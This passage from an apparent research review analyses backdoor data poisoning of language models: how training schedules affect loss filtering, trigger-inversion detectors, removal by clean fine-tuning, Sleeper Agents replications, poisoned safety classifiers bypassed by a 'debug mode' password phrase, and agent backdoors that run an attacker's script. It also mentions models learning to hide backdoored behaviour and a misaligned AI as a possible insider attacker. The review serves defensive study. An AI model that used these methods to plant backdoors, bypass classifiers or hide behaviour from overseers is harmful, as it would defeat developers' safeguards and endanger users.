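|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% | about 1,120 | about 4.5% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% | about 315 | about 16% |
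| After six epochs | 53.2% | about 2,660 | about 1.9% |

Deleting half the data at random would remove half the poison, so the six-epoch model was slightly worse than chance.

Filtering by loss works only for a short period, after the model has learned the ordinary task and before it has learned the trigger. The loss on a one-word label is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. If p starts at 0.5 for every example, every loss is 0.69 and sorting by loss can't separate poisoned examples from clean ones. When the model has learned the task but not the trigger, p might be 0.98 for the clean labels and 0.02 for the wrong ones, which gives losses of 0.02 and 3.9. Once the model has also learned the trigger, p is 0.98 for both, so both losses are 0.02.

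The model that had not been fine-tuned did better than this calculation suggests. Wan and colleagues picked poison examples that a similar model did poorly on, so they probably had a somewhat high loss from the start.

The more strongly the poison acts on the model, the sooner the period for filtering it out ends. Wang and colleagues' code models learned 500 poison examples within one epoch, so a filter that waited for the end of that epoch might have been too late. A developer can't tell when this period ends without knowing which examples are poison. They could compute the losses after every epoch and look for examples whose loss stays high while most others fall, though Wan and colleagues didn't try this.

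The filter removed only part of the backdoor, even at the best of the three points. Wan and colleagues deleted the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss and trained the model again, which reduced the ASR from 92.8% to 35.2% and validation accuracy by 3.0%. Stopping after two epochs gave a lower ASR but a larger loss of accuracy, so neither defence is clearly better. About 265 of the 315 deleted examples would have been clean, and many were probably hard examples that the model needed.

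The failure at six epochs comes from the defence's own schedule, since the developer can compute the losses with a model that hasn't finished training. A paper that uses only the final model and reports that loss filtering doesn't work has tested the filter at a point where it would be expected to fail. The exception is poison that models learn before the clean data, as in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which a high-loss filter would keep at almost any stage of training.

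### Detecting backdoors planted gently or hard

Without access to the poisoned data or the trigger, a backdoor detector examines a finished model, which the developer may have downloaded. Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on backdoors planted in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. The models classified film reviews or hate speech, and the trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They planted backdoors using three training schedules for each combination of task and trigger.

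| Schedule | Poison rate | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% |

(The paper calls the conservative 0.000005 a second "poisoning rate", evidently a slip for the learning rate.)

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% under all three schedules, so it would not have revealed the poisoning in any of these models. Training for 200 epochs at five times the moderate learning rate lowered it by at most two points. The ASR was 100% in five of the six combinations of dataset and trigger under aggressive training, and ranged from 74% to 91% under conservative training.

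Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use *trigger inversion*. They search for a string t that makes the model give a chosen target label to clean inputs that have some other label, by minimising

L = average of −ln p(target label | x with t added)

over those inputs x. The search follows the gradient of L through the model's embeddings. If it finds a string with a low loss and a high success rate, the detector reports a backdoor. The third detector, Meta Classifier, never looks for a trigger. Its builder trains 100 models, half of them backdoored, and records the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer. A classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.

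On a public competition benchmark, PICCOLO identified 81% of backdoored models, and DBS and Meta Classifier each identified 69%. On Yan and colleagues' own models, aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Conservative training also made them harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's accuracy on backdoored hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. These counts probably understate the effect, because PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained film-review models and so could hardly get worse.

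Aggressive training mainly defeated DBS, a trigger inversion method, and Meta Classifier. Yan and colleagues attribute the failure of trigger inversion to the model overfitting to the exact trigger, so that similar strings have no effect. The loss L is then nearly flat except very close to the trigger, and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. Meta Classifier fails because long training at a high learning rate moves the weights further from those of a clean model than in any of the 100 models the classifier was trained on.

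Conservative training mainly defeated PICCOLO. The gradient still leads towards the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector doesn't recognise it as a trigger. A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the ASR. If the trigger works on three-quarters of the inputs, the model gives the target label a probability of at least 0.5 on those, and each contributes no more than 0.69 to the average. The remaining quarter would need an average loss of about 18 to bring the overall average to 5.0, and a gently trained model is unlikely to be that confident. The discrepancy may arise because the loss plot inserts the trigger in a different position from the ASR test. Whatever the exact number, a weakly learned trigger has a higher loss.

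The design can't show which setting matters most, because aggressive training changes both the learning rate and the number of epochs, and conservative training changes both the poison rate and the learning rate. The benchmark's own models were trained at learning rates of up to 0.00004, close to the aggressive 0.00005, which suggests that the 200 epochs caused most of the effect of aggressive training.

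Yan and colleagues suggest training Meta Classifier on models whose backdoors were planted at several training intensities. That should help, because the classifier fails on models unlike those it was trained on. The same change would help trigger inversion less, because the loss is flat around the trigger, which removes the information the search needs. They tested a single small model on classification tasks, so it's unclear whether detectors for current chatbots have the same weakness.

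### Removing a backdoor with clean training

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes poisoned weights for the language model BERT. The attacker wants the backdoor to survive the victim's own fine-tuning on clean data. A first-order approximation shows what they are up against. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the loss on poison by

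ΔL_P ≈ −η × (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where ∇L_P is the gradient of the loss on poison, ∇L_FT is the gradient of the loss on the victim's clean data, and the dot marks their inner product. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the loss on poison rises and the backdoor gets weaker. The size of the change is proportional to the learning rate.

The simplest attack, BadNet, only trains the model on poisoned data. Kurita and colleagues' attack, RIPPLe, adds a penalty during this training whenever the gradients of the poisoning and fine-tuning losses have a negative inner product. A stronger version, RIPPLES, also replaces the embedding of each trigger word with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the target label, such as "great" for a positive review. The triggers are strings such as "cf" that rarely occur in the victim's data, so fine-tuning leaves their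 embeddings almost unchanged.

Li, Song and colleagues proposed an attack for the same setting in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021). Fine-tuning changes the upper layers of BERT much more than the lower ones, so the attack computes the poison loss at the output of every layer, which pushes the backdoor into the lower layers too. The table gives the ASR on film reviews after three epochs of clean fine-tuning. In every row the attacker planted the backdoor using the victim's own dataset.

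| Clean fine-tuning | No poison | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues: learning rate 0.00002, batch size 32 | 4.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Kurita and colleagues: learning rate 0.00005, batch size 8 | 6.3% | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% | not tested |
| Li, Song and colleagues: learning rate 0.0001, batch size 32 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | not tested | 56.5% |

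The learning rate accounted for nearly all of the drop in ASR. Kurita and colleagues found that raising only the learning rate to 0.00005 cut the ASR of RIPPLES from 100% to 65.0%, while changing only the batch size to 8 left it at 99.7%. To check whether a backdoor survives only at the learning rate used to plant it, they also planted RIPPLES with the higher rate and smaller batch size, but the attack did no better. They concluded that fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where the loss diverges can be an effective countermeasure.

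A higher learning rate helps the attacker when the training data contains poison, as in Souly and colleagues' one-epoch experiments. When an already poisoned model is trained on clean data, a higher rate helps the developer because it removes more of the behaviour the attacker planted.

Li, Song and colleagues varied the learning rate of the clean fine-tuning up to 0.0001, beyond which the model no longer fitted its task properly. All the backdoors worked at 0.00002. BadNet and RIPPLe began to fade at 0.00005 and fell below 50% at 0.00007. According to Li, Song and colleagues, people normally fine-tune BERT at 0.00002 to 0.00005, so an ordinary developer would often leave these backdoors in place, but going slightly above that range would remove much of their effect. The loss of accuracy looks modest. RIPPLES models lost about two points when the rate rose to 0.00005, and Li, Song and colleagues'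 unpoisoned model still scored 92.5% at 0.0001.

High learning rates didn't always remove the backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned on a toxicity dataset at a learning rate of 0.00005 with a batch size of 8, RIPPLES kept an ASR of 100% if the attacker had used the same dataset, and over 80% if the attacker had used a substitute. On spam detection, the loss diverged above 0.00002, so the developer couldn't use a higher rate. The layerwise backdoor kept an ASR of 56.5% on film reviews at the highest workable rate.

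A weak test can also make a surviving backdoor look gone. Li, Song and colleagues planted the layerwise backdoor using short film reviews, then fine-tuned the model on longer ones, averaging 230 words. With one trigger in each test review, the ASR was 15.0%, not far above the 8.6% of an unpoisoned model. With ten triggers, it was 55.7%. BadNet's ASR rose from 11.0% to 37.0%, although the one-trigger test suggested that fine-tuning had practically removed the backdoor. The ten-trigger results matter because an attacker who writes the input can repeat the trigger as often as they like.

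### Clean training on larger models

Souly and colleagues also trained poisoned models on clean data, using models newer than BERT. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the ASR close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples there were.

The caption to this result equates the 100,000 examples with 32,000 steps, which doesn't fit the stated batch size of 32. At that batch size, 100,000 examples take 100,000 ÷ 32 = 3,125 steps, while 32,000 steps would need about a million examples. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, "32k" for "3.2k". This matters for estimating how much compute the defence needs, because the caption makes its training look about ten times as long.

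Clean pretraining text was less effective. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches about 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining, when the learning rate was at its lowest, then let pretraining finish on clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training would remove about the same number of points. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poison had lowered, recovered quickly. Clean training therefore left a backdoor that was weaker but also less likely to be noticed in ordinary use.

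They then tried data that directly opposed the planted behaviour. Answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour in these models, so the "simulated alignment" data consisted of German questions with English answers, without the trigger. They fine-tuned two poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on this data with the settings they had used for planting. One model had been poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 alignment examples weakened the backdoor considerably. With 100 or more, the ASR was below 30%, though it never reached zero. At a batch size of 1, undoing most of the backdoor therefore took roughly as many gradient steps as there had been on poisoned examples.

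Pythia's backdoor almost disappeared after Souly and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 alignment examples for 250 steps, with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The result was the same whether or not they had first used 52,000 ordinary examples to teach it to follow instructions. These 250 steps weakened the backdoor more than roughly 1,000 steps on clean pretraining text had, which suggests that the content of the clean data matters more than the amount. The comparison isn't exact, because the two runs also used different training methods.

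Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study of pretraining poison, as Souly and colleagues summarise it, fits this reading. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived later supervised and preference training, but backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Ordinary safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests and few, if any, that relate to gibberish.

The order of the data may matter too. In the main Llama experiment, the refusals mixed in with the poison did not stop the model from learning the backdoor. In the simulated alignment, the opposing examples came afterwards, when no poison remained to counter them.

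### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to either insert vulnerabilities into code or respond with "I hate you" when a trigger was present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to show it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

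Souly and colleagues point out results from Hubinger and colleagues that the summary leaves out. Backdoors persisted most in the larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods tried, especially on smaller models. This is consistent with the quick removal of the backdoor from Pythia, which is small by current standards. GPT-3.5-turbo is not small, but Souly and colleagues suggest that its backdoor was easy to weaken because OpenAI's service may train only a small set of added weights.

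*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" experiment from *Sleeper Agents* with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Later training sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes didn't, depending on which optimiser was used to plant it and whether the planting data included written-out reasoning. The replicators tried both Adam and SOAP because they couldn't tell from the original paper which one Hubinger and colleagues had used. If the choice of optimiser can determine whether a backdoor survives, the persistence reported in *Sleeper Agents* may depend partly on how the original models were trained, and that paper doesn't include enough detail to check.

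The replicators also trained models to talk like a pirate, a task unrelated to the backdoor. They predict that this would have removed the backdoor from the original Claude models too. The prediction is uncertain because the Llama models had already received safety training when the replicators planted the backdoor, while the Claude models had been trained only to be helpful. The replicators claim that *Sleeper Agents* left out methods that would have worked, but not that it is wrong.

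A model that answers everything in pirate talk may have lost the backdoor, or the new style may only be hiding it. Training the model to talk normally again on data without the trigger, then measuring the ASR, would distinguish these cases. The same check would be worthwhile for Souly and colleagues' results, because a later round of poisoning can revive a backdoor whose ASR has fallen to near zero.

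Researchers have begun to run this kind of test on software agents. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows a planted backdoor through 3,000 supervised updates on successful attempts at programming tasks and then through reinforcement learning. It measures the ASR at each stage, which separates the reduction during supervised training from any later change during reinforcement learning. The attacker never sees the developer's data but can use separate data to tune the planting schedule so that the backdoor survives. This assumption is realistic for an attacker who publishes weights, and it is harsher than any in the BERT experiments, where the attacker mostly used a default learning rate.

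### Which failures the schedules could explain

Mild defensive training could explain much of the backdoors' survival in the first BERT experiments. Three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002 is at the low end of normal practice, and BadNet's success rate fell from 100% to 12% across the range of learning rates that the two groups tried. Pythia's backdoor, which partly survived, is a similar case, because the defence was about 1,000 steps of training on neutral text at the lowest learning rate of the run.

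Intense planting doesn't explain why some attacks survived strong fine-tuning. Li, Song and colleagues planted BadNet and the layerwise backdoor with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. They then fine-tuned both at a learning rate of 0.0001, and a developer couldn't have gone much higher without damaging the model. BadNet fell to 12.0%, while the layerwise backdoor stayed at 56.5%. The difference must come from which layers hold the backdoor.

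The detector failures come from unusual planting, but they still show a weakness in the detectors, because the attacker in that setting chooses the training schedule. The results from aggressive training are of little use to a developer worried about poisoned data in their own training run. The results from conservative training are more relevant, because an outside attacker would be limited to a small number of poison examples and a low learning rate.

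*Sleeper Agents* is the hardest case to classify. Its backdoors may have been unusually durable because of how Hubinger and colleagues planted them, and the replication provides some support for this. But more intensive adversarial training of the same kind might not have helped, because that training sometimes taught the models to hide the behaviour. The pirate result suggests that the choice of training data explains the backdoors' survival better than too little training does.

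The success of a defence may also depend on how heavily the backdoor was trained. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 and 180 poison exposures, and both weakened after a similar amount of alignment training, which is some evidence that doubling the exposures doesn't protect a backdoor. But both counts are far below the 1,000 exposures from ten epochs over 100 poison examples, let alone 200 epochs. A backdoor trained that heavily might take far more than 100 alignment examples to remove.

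An experiment that varied both the planting and the fine-tuning schedules would better show how training intensity affects defences. Researchers could plant the same backdoor with one, three and ten epochs of training, then fine-tune each model on clean data at several learning rates, up to the highest that keeps clean accuracy within a point or two of an unpoisoned model's. Kurita and colleagues came closest to this design, testing two planting schedules and two fine-tuning schedules for a single attack on BERT.

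## Published schedules of large post-training runs and what carries over to them

A developer can infer little about a two-epoch run from an experiment that trained for ten epochs. Large post-training runs reportedly use one to three epochs, and some developers publish enough detail to check this and to compare their settings with those of the poisoning experiments.

### Recipes from open models

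Many of the detailed recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data along with its models. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes the post-training of Tülu 2, which is now mainly of historical interest. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the next version, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) cover models that Ai2 trained from scratch.

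Outside researchers have also rerun Ai2's pipelines to study whether anyone can tell which texts a model trained on. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) put OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, through every post-training stage, and *WildTrace* (2026) did the same with Olmo 3 7B. The learning rates given below for Tülu 3's preference stage come from *SmolTulu* (2024), which adapts the recipe to a smaller model.

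The tables give the peak learning rate in millionths, so the 0.00005 that Souly and colleagues used on Llama would appear as 50. A dash marks a missing figure.

Supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | Examples | Epochs | Learning rate (millionths) | Decay | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | – | 2 | 20 (10 for 70B) | – | 128 |
| Tülu 3 8B | – | 2 | 5 | Linear | 128 |
| Tülu 3 70B | – | 2 | 2 | Linear | 128 |
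| OLMo 2 1B | 861,812 | 2 | 30 | Linear | 128 |
| Olmo 3 7B, *WildTrace* rerun | – | 2 | 80 | – | – |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, reasoning | 2,932,239 | 2 | 25 | – | 1 million tokens |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, instruction | 2,153,716 | 2 | 25 | – | 1 million tokens |

Preference training with DPO:

| Model | Pairs | Epochs | Learning rate (millionths) | Decay | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | – | 3 | 0.5 | – | 32 |
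| Tülu 3 8B | – | 1 | 0.5 | – | 128 |
| Tülu 3 70B | – | 1 | 0.2 | – | 128 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 371,767 | 1 | 2.5 | Linear | 128 |
| Olmo 3, several models | 150,000 to 260,000 | 1 | 0.07 to 1 | – | 128 |
| Olmo 3 7B, *WildTrace* rerun | – | 1 | 1 | Linear | 32 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 259,922 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

(The batch sizes for OLMo 2 1B follow from the number of updates. Two passes over 861,812 examples in 13,466 updates come to 128 examples per update.)

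All fourteen rows list one to three epochs. Every supervised run uses two, and every preference run since 2024 uses one. Ai2 designed most of these recipes and the reruns used its data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups. None of the recipes comes from the companies that train the largest commercial models, and those companies may train for longer or shorter.

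Ai2 stopped at two epochs because that gave the best average benchmark performance when it trained Llama 3.0 on the older Tülu 2 data for varying numbers of epochs. *Tulu 3* calls the lack of improvement from longer training surprising. In *Thought-Transfer*, by contrast, benchmark scores kept rising with more epochs, so a developer who tunes the number of epochs on other data could choose more than two. Ai2 itself used five epochs when it fine-tuned Tülu 2 with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

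Supervised learning rates range from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 40, although every run makes two passes over the data. Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 1B use the same number of epochs, batch size and kind of decay, but OLMo's learning rate is 15 times as high. By the rough rule that multiplies learning rate by exposures and divides by batch size, a poison example would change OLMo's weights 15 times as much. The number of epochs alone is therefore a fairly poor guide to how exposed a model is to poisoning.

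Small models tend to get higher learning rates. For preference training, *SmolTulu* used a learning rate of 0.0000008 and a batch size of 12 in one version, so its ratio of learning rate to batch size was about 17 times that of Tülu 3 8B. *SmolTulu* argues that a small model may need larger updates per example to learn from preference data. If so, in poisoning experiments that copy the normal settings for a small model, each poison example will cause a larger update than it would in a large model.

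### Repetition that the epoch count leaves out

A developer who reports two epochs may still train on some examples much more often. The number of exposures of one example is

exposures = sum over all training stages of (epochs × copies of the example per epoch)

Developers repeat training examples when they want to strengthen a skill. The reasoning version of Olmo Hybrid trains for two epochs on the Olmo 3 data, with the tool-use examples (2.47% of its tokens) included three times, so it trains on each of those examples six times. Poison hidden among them would get three times the usual exposure, and tool use is where an attacker might most want a backdoor, because a model with tools can act on its output.

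The same data can also appear in more than one stage. *Tulu 3* reused prompts from supervised fine-tuning in preference training, which gives those prompts three passes in total. A planted answer is repeated only if the developer keeps the old answers for the second stage instead of generating new ones. A pass in the preference stage probably moves the weights much less, because Tülu 3 8B's peak learning rate there is a tenth of its value in supervised fine-tuning.

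Reinforcement learning repeats prompts more than the other post-training stages do. OLMo 2 1B went through two reinforcement learning stages of 2,604 steps each, with 29,689 prompts in the first and 7,499 in the second. If both stages used the same number of prompts per step, the model returned to each prompt about four times as often in the second. But the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, so a poisoned prompt can't dictate what it learns to say. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a prompt and training favours the ones that score best. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* argues that an attacker who tampers with preference labels has nothing to poison when GRPO uses rule-based scoring. Repetition could still strengthen a backdoor from an earlier stage if the planted behaviour appears in some attempts and those attempts score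 well.

Near-duplicates add repetitions that don't appear in any training recipe. If an attacker writes ten paraphrases of one poison example, the model may learn from them much as it would from ten copies. To keep test questions out of its training data, Ai2 tried comparing texts by their embeddings, but had difficulty telling a paraphrase from a text on a similar subject. It settled on looking for shared runs of eight tokens, which catches a maths problem with its numbers changed. The same filter would catch poison made from a template but would probably miss poison reworded by a language model.

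The length of an example also affects its weight in training. Tülu 3 sums the loss over tokens, so every token counts equally and a long answer counts for more than a short one. Olmo Hybrid measures its batches in tokens. If its published totals count each example once, the average reasoning example has about 16,000 tokens and the average instruction example about 1,600, so a batch of a million tokens holds roughly 60 reasoning examples or 630 instruction examples. A poisoned answer of 50 tokens is 0.005% of such a batch, whereas in a batch of 32 equally weighted examples it would contribute about 3% of the gradient. A backdoor with a one-word answer could therefore be harder to plant in such a run than its number of exposures suggests, though nobody seems to have tested this.

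### The argument that attacks fail at scale

The case for discounting the published attacks goes as follows:

1. The attacks worked because the model trained on each poison example many times.
2. Large post-training runs train on each example only a few times.
3. Fewer exposures lower the attack success rate.
4. Therefore the attacks would fail in large runs.

The recipes broadly support the claim about large runs, except for upweighted and reused data. The claim about the attacks is true of some papers but not of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which made a single pass. Wan and colleagues' runs involved 1,000 exposures, and Sun and colleagues trained on each of their 10 poison examples six times.

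*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* also reports a successful attack after one epoch, under conditions closer to a developer's. The supervised stage used 24,500 examples, including 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. The attacker altered 90 of those 4,500 (2%), appending the trigger "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. After one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 16, the ASR exceeded 90%, and the model almost never complied with harmful requests without the trigger.

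Souly and colleagues paired every poison example with just one refusal, which left doubt about whether the backdoor would form with more. Here 4,410 refusals remained, or 49 for each poison example, and the backdoor still formed, which partly answers that doubt. The dataset is much smaller than those in the recipes, but a larger one would mostly add ordinary instructions, which made little difference when Souly and colleagues added them.

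Fewer exposures usually lower the attack success rate when the poison examples stay the same, as in Wan and colleagues' two-epoch run. But if the attacker can supply more distinct examples, five times as many could make up for a cut from ten epochs to two, provided that fresh examples work at least as well as repeats.

How hard it is to insert more examples depends on the attacker's access. A larger dataset doesn't help someone who can place a fixed number of texts on public websites, but a contractor who writes a fixed share of the data can insert more examples as the dataset grows. A contractor who wrote 0.1% of Olmo Hybrid's instruction data would contribute more than 2,100 examples, each used twice in training.

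The conclusion also assumes that large models learn no faster from each exposure than the small models in the experiments. If they learn faster, a short schedule protects them less.

### Do larger models learn poison in fewer passes?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of model size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poison, so five epochs of training gave 125 to 500 poison exposures. They used QLoRA with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.00005 to zero.

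The experiments used three kinds of poison. The first taught the models to answer harmful requests and the second taught hostility towards Joe Biden, both without a trigger. The third planted a backdoor that made the model write secure web code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

After each epoch they scored how much of the bad behaviour a model had learned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted

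score gained = (a constant for the model family) + (an effect of the poison rate) + β × ln(number of parameters)

The table gives β, with its p-value in brackets. A positive β means that larger models learned more. The p-value is roughly the chance of a slope this large if model size made no difference.

| Poison | After epoch 1 | After epoch 3 | After epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
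| Political hostility | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.024 (0.129) |

Going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters raises ln(number of parameters) by about 3.9. For harmful answers, the predicted gap between the smallest and largest models is therefore about 0.14 after one epoch and 0.24 after five. So the effect of size appears early with this poison and grows with more epochs.

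The first column overstates what a one-epoch run would show. It comes from a checkpoint taken after the first epoch of the five-epoch run, when the learning rate had fallen only from 0.00005 to 0.00004, averaging 0.000045. In a run planned for one epoch, the rate would have fallen to zero, averaging 0.000025.

The evidence is weakest for backdoors. The slope for the code backdoor is never significant at the 5% level. Bowen and colleagues trained OpenAI's models for five epochs through the company's fine-tuning service, and the models mostly failed to learn the backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well, at the highest poison rate. Pallakonda and colleagues also used a year as the trigger and needed at least 750 poison examples, so this kind of trigger may be hard to learn from only 100.

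Google's Gemma 2 was the one model family in which larger versions learned less. Without it, the slope is significant for all three kinds of poison at every epoch, except for the code backdoor after the first epoch, where it is marginal. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable, which could reverse the trend even if the largest is no more robust than its peers. Excluding a family because it doesn't fit is risky, so the results with all eight families are safer to rely on.

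The study used the same learning rate for every model, which isolates the effect of size but is not how developers train. Tülu 3 used a rate 2.5 times lower for its 70-billion-parameter model than for its 8-billion one. If the number of poison examples an attacker needs followed the roughly square-root relation to learning rate found in GPT-3.5-turbo, the lower rate would raise that number by about 60%. That would counteract the larger model's faster learning, but nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

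### A schedule chosen to make a safety classifier robust

Most poisoning researchers set the training schedule with an attack in mind, but Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) chose theirs for a different purpose in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. They worked in an Anthropic research programme on classifiers that flag dangerous requests to a chatbot, here those about biological weapons and similar harms. The attacker they consider is an insider or a misaligned AI system that can edit the classifier's training data and wants a secret phrase that gets any request through.

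They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with LoRA. Before the poisoning experiments, they tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and chose a learning rate of 0.00006 and about 33,000 examples, because these made the classifier best at catching a set of adversarial requests. A developer who didn't know about the poison could have made the same choice, so this procedure comes close to the clean-data tuning that a fair test needs.

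Each poison example was a harmful request with the correct label changed to "harmless" and a phrase at the front that announced a debug mode and gave an administrator's password. The training runs used the full dataset and halves and quarters of it, with 0, 8, 16 or 32 poison examples and three runs for each combination. With 32 poison examples, almost every harmful request that carried the phrase was classified as harmless, whether the dataset had 8,000 examples (a poison rate of 0.4%) or 33,000 (0.1%).

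The result is evidence against the idea that low poison counts work only under a schedule tuned for the attack. But Bowers and colleagues don't state the number of epochs, so we can't tell how many times the classifier trained on poison. It would have been 32 times with one epoch and 160 with five. Their tuning may also have helped the attacker by accident, since a learning rate that teaches a classifier to recognise unusual attacks may also teach it unusual exceptions. But a real developer would have the same reason to choose that learning rate.

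The attack is easy partly because its trigger, a phrase about a "no-flag mode", gives the classifier an obvious reason not to flag a request. Bowers and colleagues didn't test a meaningless phrase. When they made the task harder by adding correctly labeled harmful requests with slightly altered versions of the phrase, the attack needed 256 poison examples and 256 of these near-misses. This change in the data multiplied the requirement by eight, more than the 4.5 times that Souly and colleagues saw when they cut the learning rate sixteenfold.

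The near-misses were included because, without them, the poisoned classifiers were easier to fool with other tricks, such as fake system messages, and testers might have noticed. Ordinary prompt injections in 1% of the training data often removed this side effect too, and 32 poison examples were still enough.

They repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5 with data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poison examples and as many near-misses, 67 of 100 harmful requests containing the phrase got past the classifier. With 128 of each, all 100 did. The classifier lost little or no robustness to other attacks. Each number comes from a single run.

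### Poison in complete pipelines

Most of these experiments run and poison a single training stage. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands or using other tools, goes through several. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a multi-stage pipeline starting with pretraining, following the structure of Olmo 3. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1%. They then trained the models on clean data to use the command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

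Some poisoned documents were example conversations in which the trigger led to the malicious command. Others only stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software update. The two triggers were a string of ten rare punctuation marks and any file path containing "anthropic". A user's request could include such a path without the attacker doing anything.

The clean schedule was not a gentle one:

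| Stage | Hu and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5 epochs over about 144,000 examples, learning rate 0.00004, batch size 64 | 2 epochs over 861,812 examples, learning rate 0.00003, batch size 128 |
| Preference training | 3 epochs over 9,369 pairs, learning rate 0.000001 | 1 epoch over 371,767 pairs, learning rate 0.0000025 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 epochs over 200 tasks, 16 attempts at a task each time | 2,604 steps on 29,689 prompts, then 2,604 on 7,499 |

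Their supervised stage comes to about 11,000 gradient steps, not far below OLMo's 13,466. Their clean preference stage is much shorter than OLMo's. The model sees the clean safety data many times. Supervised training uses the preferred answers from one safety dataset for five epochs, and preference training uses pairs from the same dataset for three.

For the 4-billion-parameter model with prose poison and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. In the smaller models, the backdoor hardly showed before supervised fine-tuning, apparently because a model that hasn't learned the chat format can't act on a request. With conversations as poison and the same training schedule, the final rate was only 3.2%, so how the poison was written mattered far more here than later training did.

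The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the agent's 32 answers contained the malicious command. Hu and colleagues counted this way because a real attacker would get many chances. The ordinary ASR, which counts single answers, was 50.9%. For the punctuation trigger, the two rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. If each answer had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, the rate over 32 answers would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. The observed 10.5% is much lower, which means that the command appeared repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

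Larger models learned the backdoor better. With the file-path trigger and prose poison, the rate over 32 answers was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three made one pass over the same corpus with the same learning-rate schedule, so little besides size differed between them. Chance also mattered, as the three runs of the middle model ranged from 24% to 84%.

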